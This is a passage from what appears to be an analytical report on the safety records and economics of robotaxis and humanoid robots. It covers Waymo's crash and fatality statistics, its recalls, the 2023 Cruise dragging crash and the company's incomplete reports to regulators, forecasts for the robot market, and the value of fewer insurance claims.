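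Waymo's method matches San Francisco more closely, although it involves more modelling. A more cautious test compares Waymo's own latest count with the human injury crash rate for the wider area, corrected for unreported crashes. That benchmark is about 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 64% lower.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

At least two fatal crashes involved a driverless Waymo car before the end of June 2026, and a third followed in August.

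- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A speeding driver hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* describes this as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car with nobody inside.
- **Tempe, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing for a pedestrian. Less than a second later, another car struck the motorcyclist and drove off, according to the company's account in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025).
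- **Dallas, August 2026.** An SUV struck a pedestrian and threw the person into a Waymo, as reported by Ardary (2026), in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*. The Waymo was in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Waymo counted three crashes with serious injury or death through June, so at most one more crash in that period could have been fatal, unless police reports are missing. The count covers only the five areas in the table above, which do not include Dallas. The death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018 is not comparable because a safety driver was at the wheel.

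Waymo's mileage falls just short of the 275 million miles that the RAND formula requires when there have been no fatal crashes. Because there have been two, Waymo needs 578 million miles.

That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts each death once, while Waymo's record includes any fatal crash involving one of its cars. The IIHS data allow a fairer comparison. In the four urban areas IIHS studied, 4,895 human drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles driven off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The table shows how far a fleet would have to drive to show with 95% confidence that it beats each rate.

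| Fatal crashes | Miles needed, national death rate | Miles needed, local fatal-crash rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

At the local rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with two counted for Waymo. The chance of two or fewer at that rate is 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If a third fatal crash belongs in the count, the relevant chance is that of three or fewer, which is 15%. The local rate may also be too high a benchmark for Waymo. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and crashes on slow streets are less often deadly.

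The fleet could drive another 14 million miles in about a month, but each new fatal crash adds roughly 70 million miles to the mileage required. Waymo does not report a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result.

These tests do not account for who caused a crash, and in all three cases another road user appears to have started it. If half of the human drivers in fatal crashes were mainly responsible for them, human drivers would have caused about three fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, with about a 5% chance of causing none. This is encouraging, but the one-half share is assumed, and the accounts of the crashes come partly from Waymo.

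Waymo's crash record can also include injuries that happened before its car was involved, because Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury in the whole sequence. In July 2026, for example, a car in Los Angeles seriously injured a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. This method is fair as long as the human benchmark classifies crashes the same way, which police records generally do.

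### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

No other company's crash rate can be checked in this way, because NHTSA's reporting order does not cover miles driven and IIHS found that only Waymo had volunteered enough mileage data. Zoox had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample, ten of them serious enough to report to the police. Ten crashes would be half the human rate over five million miles, but about two and a half times the human rate over one million. The study classed none of the ten as driverless, so even Zoox's total mileage would reveal little about how its cars perform without a safety driver.

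Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period IIHS studied, and at first kept an employee in each car. A crash rate for that service would mix the software's performance with the employee's, unless Tesla reported the two kinds of driving separately. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025), after Tesla submitted many crash reports months late. The late reports were not limited to robotaxis.

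Redactions make the reports harder to use. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the crash descriptions had some text blacked out, and that companies had withheld a few entirely. Without a description, outsiders can't tell whether the car hit something or was hit. Waymo hid the day and the street names even in the fairly detailed Scottsdale report.

Comparisons over time are also difficult because NHTSA raised the damage threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025, so a company's crash count could fall without any improvement in its driving. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place, with separate totals for driving with and without a person in control. They also want NHTSA to ban fully redacted crash descriptions.

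Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu do most of their driverless driving in China, where NHTSA's order does not apply. No official Chinese data set appears to pair crashes with miles, and the fleets' growth and revenue per car do not measure safety, so outsiders cannot compare these companies' safety with Waymo's.

A company would not need a huge fleet to make a useful comparison with human drivers. If its cars drove 920,000 miles in Austin without an injury crash, that would show with 95% confidence that their injury crash rate is below 3.25 per million miles, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there.

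### What crash rates leave out

A car can break traffic law many times without hitting anyone. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reported that a Waymo had passed a stopped school bus while children could have been getting on or off (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By January 2026, the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes by Waymos that school year, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

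NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault in which Waymo's cars would stop or slow for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The report also discusses features meant to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule for one situation caused errors in another. Waymo finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December. Cars do not have to go to a workshop for a software recall of this kind.

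The problem continued after the update. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin in January 2026, including one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update.

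The update may still have lowered the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. If the cars drove four times as much near school buses after the update as before, an unchanged rate would put 80% of the incidents after it, and a lower rate could still put more than half there. To judge the change, NHTSA would need the number of times the cars met a stopped bus in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that even the total number of incidents is hidden from the public, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

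Two other recalls in 2026 led Waymo to restrict where its cars drive while it worked on the software. In one, cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20. In the other, cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to NHTSA. That recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026). Waymo's safety comparison excludes freeways, so any crashes of this kind would not appear in it.

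Some crashes are counted in the statistics but can't be judged by a rate alone. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, so this counts as one pedestrian injury crash. NHTSA (2026) notes that it was drop-off time and that other children and a crossing guard were nearby. The small change in the car's injury rate matters less for judging it than whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

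Blocked roads do not count as crashes either, even if they delay urgent help. After a gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews until a deputy constable got in and drove it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). Explosions are rare, but many cars can block roads at once, as they did during the stoppage in San Francisco the previous December.

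Waymo counts only crashes in which its own car makes contact. Its statistics therefore include a crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, but omit one in which a driver swerves around the Waymo and hits someone else. Police records have the same gap for human drivers, but human drivers seldom stop in a traffic lane to wait for remote advice. A separate count of how often and for how long robotaxis block lanes would cover this risk and the delays to ambulances and fire engines.

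## The size of the markets and the cost of failures

Factories around the world use about five million industrial robots, but few of them rely on machine learning. Robotaxis and humanoids do, but only thousands of each are at work. Most of the money people expect these newer machines to make has yet to be earned, and the forecasts assume that the machines will become reliable enough to work in far larger numbers.

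### Robots in use and robots sold

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, publishes the most widely used counts of robots. According to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025, to more than double the number seven years earlier. China installed 354,000 robots that year, 59% of the world total, and the United States installed almost 38,500.

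IFR separately counts service robots, which work outside manufacturing, for example carrying goods, cleaning floors or assisting surgeons. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) gives the latest sales, in an IFR press release republished by LiveNews.co.nz.

| Type of robot | Sold or installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial robots | more than 600,000 | +11% |
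| Professional service robots | almost 250,000 | +24% |
| Transport and logistics robots (part of the row above) | 117,500 | +21% |
| Surgical robots | 8,400 | +57% |
| Household and other consumer robots | almost 34.2 million | +37% |
| Full-size humanoids | about 7,000 | first count |

The service-robot figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes every year, and IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. For example, consumer sales growth of 37% to 34.2 million implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the previous year's report counted only 20.1 million.

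In January 2026, IFR valued annual industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion but did not say which year this covered. If it was 2024, when factories installed 542,000 robots, the average price was about $31,000. That price usually excludes the gripper, the guards and the engineering work, which can cost more than the arm. The consultancy Deloitte expects revenue of $21 billion in 2030, which it calls almost twice the 2024 level. That implies about $11 billion for 2024, so even for conventional robots, estimates of the market differ by about a third.

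### How few depend on learned components

There is no official count of robots with learned components. In a position paper, the IFR describes machine learning as common in computer vision, such as for recognising and sorting objects, but calls reinforcement learning "still emerging in industrial settings". Most industrial arms still repeat programmed movements. A warehouse cart can follow a map using conventional software, with perhaps one neural network to identify obstacles.

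*Physical AI targets factory assembly pain points* (Chuang, 2026) reports a survey figure from Deloitte's Taiwanese firm that only 3% of companies have broadly integrated "physical AI" into their operations. The firm blames slow adoption partly on safety and compliance. The 3% is a share of companies rather than robots, so multiplying it by five million would not give a meaningful number of AI robots.

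Household robots probably include many more learned components, since some vacuum cleaners use neural networks to avoid shoes and cables. But a vacuum cleaner that fails to recognise a sock does little harm. According to IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots*, 97% of the consumer robots sold in 2024 were for domestic chores. Suppliers sold only 536 robots for care at home, or one for every 37,500 consumer robots, and the demands on safety and reliability are higher for these robots.

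### Humanoids

The 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 equal about 1% of the industrial robots installed that year. Many of them were not doing productive work, according to Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Research institutions bought them, and so did companies that wanted to record training data. Carmakers, among the main early users, had "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids in their plants.

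At Deloitte's estimated price of $14,000 to $18,000, 7,000 humanoids would be worth roughly $100 million to $125 million, less than 1% of the value of industrial robot installations. According to the IFR release, most humanoid applications are still specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. The IFR adds that humanoids are expensive to train and maintain, and that the financial case for buying them is still weak, especially for factories.

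A humanoid robot has to compete with people and with conventional robot arms, which rarely fail at repetitive work. Its advantage is in varied work, where learned policies are least reliable.

### Robotaxis and trucks

Robotaxis are further along. Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles without a driver each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In September 2026 the service was open to the public in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix.

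California publishes the most exact ride figures. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). It had about 2,100 cars in its two main Californian cities, so each car gave roughly 24 rides a day. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, does not report Waymo's revenue separately. At an assumed $20 a ride, Waymo's California service would take in about $370 million a year, or $480 per car per day. Pony.ai takes in far less in Guangzhou, RMB 299 (about $42) per car per day, mainly because rides in China are much cheaper. A given rate of call-outs is therefore much harder for a Chinese operator to afford, unless its staff costs are lower by a similar factor.

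Driverless trucking is much smaller. Aurora began hauling freight without a human driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025. It reported revenue of about $3 million for that year and losses in the hundreds of millions. One attraction of driverless trucks is that they do not have to stop for the rest periods the law requires of human drivers.

### What the forecasts assume

Waymo wants to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, up from about 4,000 in October, according to a Semafor report described in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. At the current 50,000 miles per car per year, 20,000 cars would drive a billion miles a year. If the rate of crashes with serious injury or death stayed at one per 90 million miles, the fleet would have about 11 such crashes a year. Human drivers would have far more over the same distance, but a Waymo crash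 would be in the news nearly every month. The plan relies on regulators and passengers judging the fleet by its crash rate rather than its number of crashes.

Forecasts for humanoids depend on a much larger improvement. Bank of America estimates that manufacturers will ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Deloitte expects 15,000 humanoids for industrial use in 2026. The two may define humanoids differently, but a sixfold gap in forecasts for the current year suggests that forecasts for later years are very uncertain. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject, because investment banks earn fees when robot companies raise money and Deloitte advises businesses on adopting new technology.

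Laboratories are unlikely to buy over a million humanoids a year, so the 2030 forecast depends on ordinary employers buying them. Suppose a million humanoids each attempt one task a minute, and a person takes three minutes to deal with each failure. At a 96% success rate, one attendant who is busy 60% of the time can support five robots, so the million robots need 200,000 attendants on duty. At 99.8%, one attendant can support 100 robots, so 10,000 are enough. A forecast of this size depends on something close to the second case, or on most failures being minor enough that nobody has to fix them.

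Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, forecasts a $5 trillion humanoid market by 2050, with about a billion robots in use. Deloitte cites this estimate, but its own optimistic figure for 2032 is $1 billion. The market would have to grow about 60% a year for 18 years to get from $1 billion to $5 trillion.

A billion robots would also need to be very safe. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and seriously injured someone once per million hours, there would be two million serious injuries a year. At one injury per billion hours, there would be 2,000. Testing a humanoid to that standard before release is impractical, so the forecast depends on safeguards that work independently of the learned policy. Those safeguards are still under development for robots that can fall over.

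The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade association, expects installations of industrial robots to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year after 2026. The IFR has an incentive to be optimistic, but conventional arms could supply most of this growth without any breakthrough in learned policies. Deloitte had assumed about 500,000 installations in 2025, and the actual number was more than 600,000.

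### The end of Cruise

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), was Waymo's closest American rival in 2023. In August of that year, California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, having spent more than $10 billion on the company since 2016.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over. It drove about 20 more feet, at about 7 miles per hour, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

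Another driver caused the first impact, but Cruise was responsible for the dragging. Pulling over is normally a safe fallback, but it was dangerous here because the car had lost track of the person it had just hit. A rule to stay still after any impact would not have depended on this faulty perception, unlike a rule to stay still only after hitting a pedestrian.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about five million miles without a driver. Even if the rate were once every 10 million miles, the fleet would have had only a 39% chance of encountering the fault in that distance. A fleet of Waymo's present size would encounter such a fault between two and 20 times a year.

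**What Cruise told regulators.** Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported that they tried to show the full video, had trouble with the internet connection, and did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had not seen that part of the video and learned of it from another agency, which Cruise disputed. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

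On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The state's utilities regulator also suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about 900 jobs, nearly a quarter of its workforce.

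The direct payments were small for a company of this size.

| Recipient | Amount | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pedestrian | $8 million to $12 million, according to press reports | Her injuries |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report to a federal investigation |
| California's utilities regulator | $112,500 | Withholding information |

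All three penalties were for what Cruise reported rather than how its car drove. Together with the settlement, they come to between $10 million and $14 million. Cruise had lost about $1.9 billion, or $7 million a day, in the first nine months of 2023, before the crash. The payments equal at most about two days of those losses.

The lost permits mattered far more. It is hard to say whether honest reporting would have saved them, because the DMV also objected to how the cars drove. But an earlier case suggests it might have limited the damage. When a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, but left the permits in place. A full account of the October crash could plausibly have led to a recall and another temporary limit. The incomplete account gave regulators, who depend on companies for most of their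 evidence, a reason to doubt everything else Cruise told them.

The suspension took away Cruise's prospect of earning back the money it had lost, but it did not increase the company's losses, which fell to about $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2024, after the job cuts. Cruise resumed some driving with people behind the wheel, but it never reopened its driverless service to the public, and Waymo kept expanding.

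When GM gave up in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to build a large business and the growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year, and moved the technical work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. If GM's explanation is taken at face value, continuing losses were the immediate cause. Argo AI, a driverless-car company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022 without a comparable crash or disclosure scandal, which supports that reading. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

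GM had spent most of the $10 billion before the crash, and Cruise would have needed billions more even with its permits, so the crash alone did not cause the loss. The crash and the way Cruise reported it probably took away GM's option to continue on reasonable terms, which may have been worth a great deal.

### What fewer insurance claims are worth

Insurance claims are another way to price reliability, because insurers pay according to who was liable. In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, published a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. They compared claims against Waymo with a benchmark for human drivers from the same areas, built from more than 500,000 claims and over 200 billion miles of driving.

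| Claims for harm to others | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% (78% to 95%) |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% (72% to 99%) |

The intervals are calculated here from Waymo's claim counts alone. The researchers also compared Waymo with recent car models, many of which have features such as automatic emergency braking. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

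The study updates one from 2023, which covered 3.8 million miles and found no injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims. Waymo employees co-wrote both studies, and some injury claims take years to settle. Even so, claims are a useful check on crash counts because they mostly exclude crashes that someone else caused, such as when another driver hits a stopped Waymo.

The saving per mile is modest. In 2022, the average US liability claim cost about $26,500 for injuries and $6,600 for property damage. At those averages, the human drivers' claims in the table cost about 4.7 cents per mile and Waymo's about 0.4 cents, a saving of 4.3 cents. If a five-mile ride also involves five empty miles, the saving is 43 cents, or about 2% of a $20 fare. The saving could be larger because insurance usually costs more for taxis than for private cars. Removing the driver's wages would still save far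 more.

A wealthy company may also pay much more than the average for a severe crash. One $10 million settlement, about what Cruise reportedly paid, would use up the savings from more than 230 million miles, nearly all the miles Waymo had driven without a driver by June 2026. The financial value of fewer claims therefore depends heavily on avoiding rare, severe crashes, and a record of nine property damage claims and two injury claims provides little evidence about those.

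### The national cost of road crashes

Society has much more to gain than the operators do. NHTSA estimates that road crashes in 2019 cost the United States $340 billion in medical care, lost work, property damage, congestion and other expenses. Adding a value for lost life and quality of life raises the total to almost $1.4 trillion. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so crashes cost about 10 cents per mile, or 42 cents with lost life and quality of life included.

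If reliable automation cut these costs by 80% across all vehicles, roughly the reduction Waymo reports in injury crashes, the country would save about $270 billion a year in economic costs and $1.1 trillion in all. This is an upper bound rather than a forecast, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and Waymo has not shown that its cars are reliable on icy country roads.

Today's fleet accounts for very little of this. Waymo drives 200 million miles a year, about one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. At the national average cost, an 80% reduction over those miles is worth about $67 million a year by the broader measure. A fleet of 20,000 cars driving a billion miles would save about $340 million.

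Empty driving reduces the gain. If a robotaxi drives two miles in total for every mile with a passenger, an 80% reduction per mile becomes a 60% reduction per passenger mile, compared with people driving themselves. Conventional taxis also drive empty, so the loss is smaller when a robotaxi replaces a conventional taxi.

By the broader measure, the 80% reduction is worth about 34 cents per mile, roughly eight times the estimated saving on insurance claims. The gap is partly because liability insurance doesn't cover a driver's own injuries and payments seldom reflect the full value of a life. A company that considered only its insurance costs would spend too little on preventing crashes. Cruise's losses gave its competitors a stronger financial reason to be careful, since a company can lose its permits over a crash that costs its insurer comparatively little.
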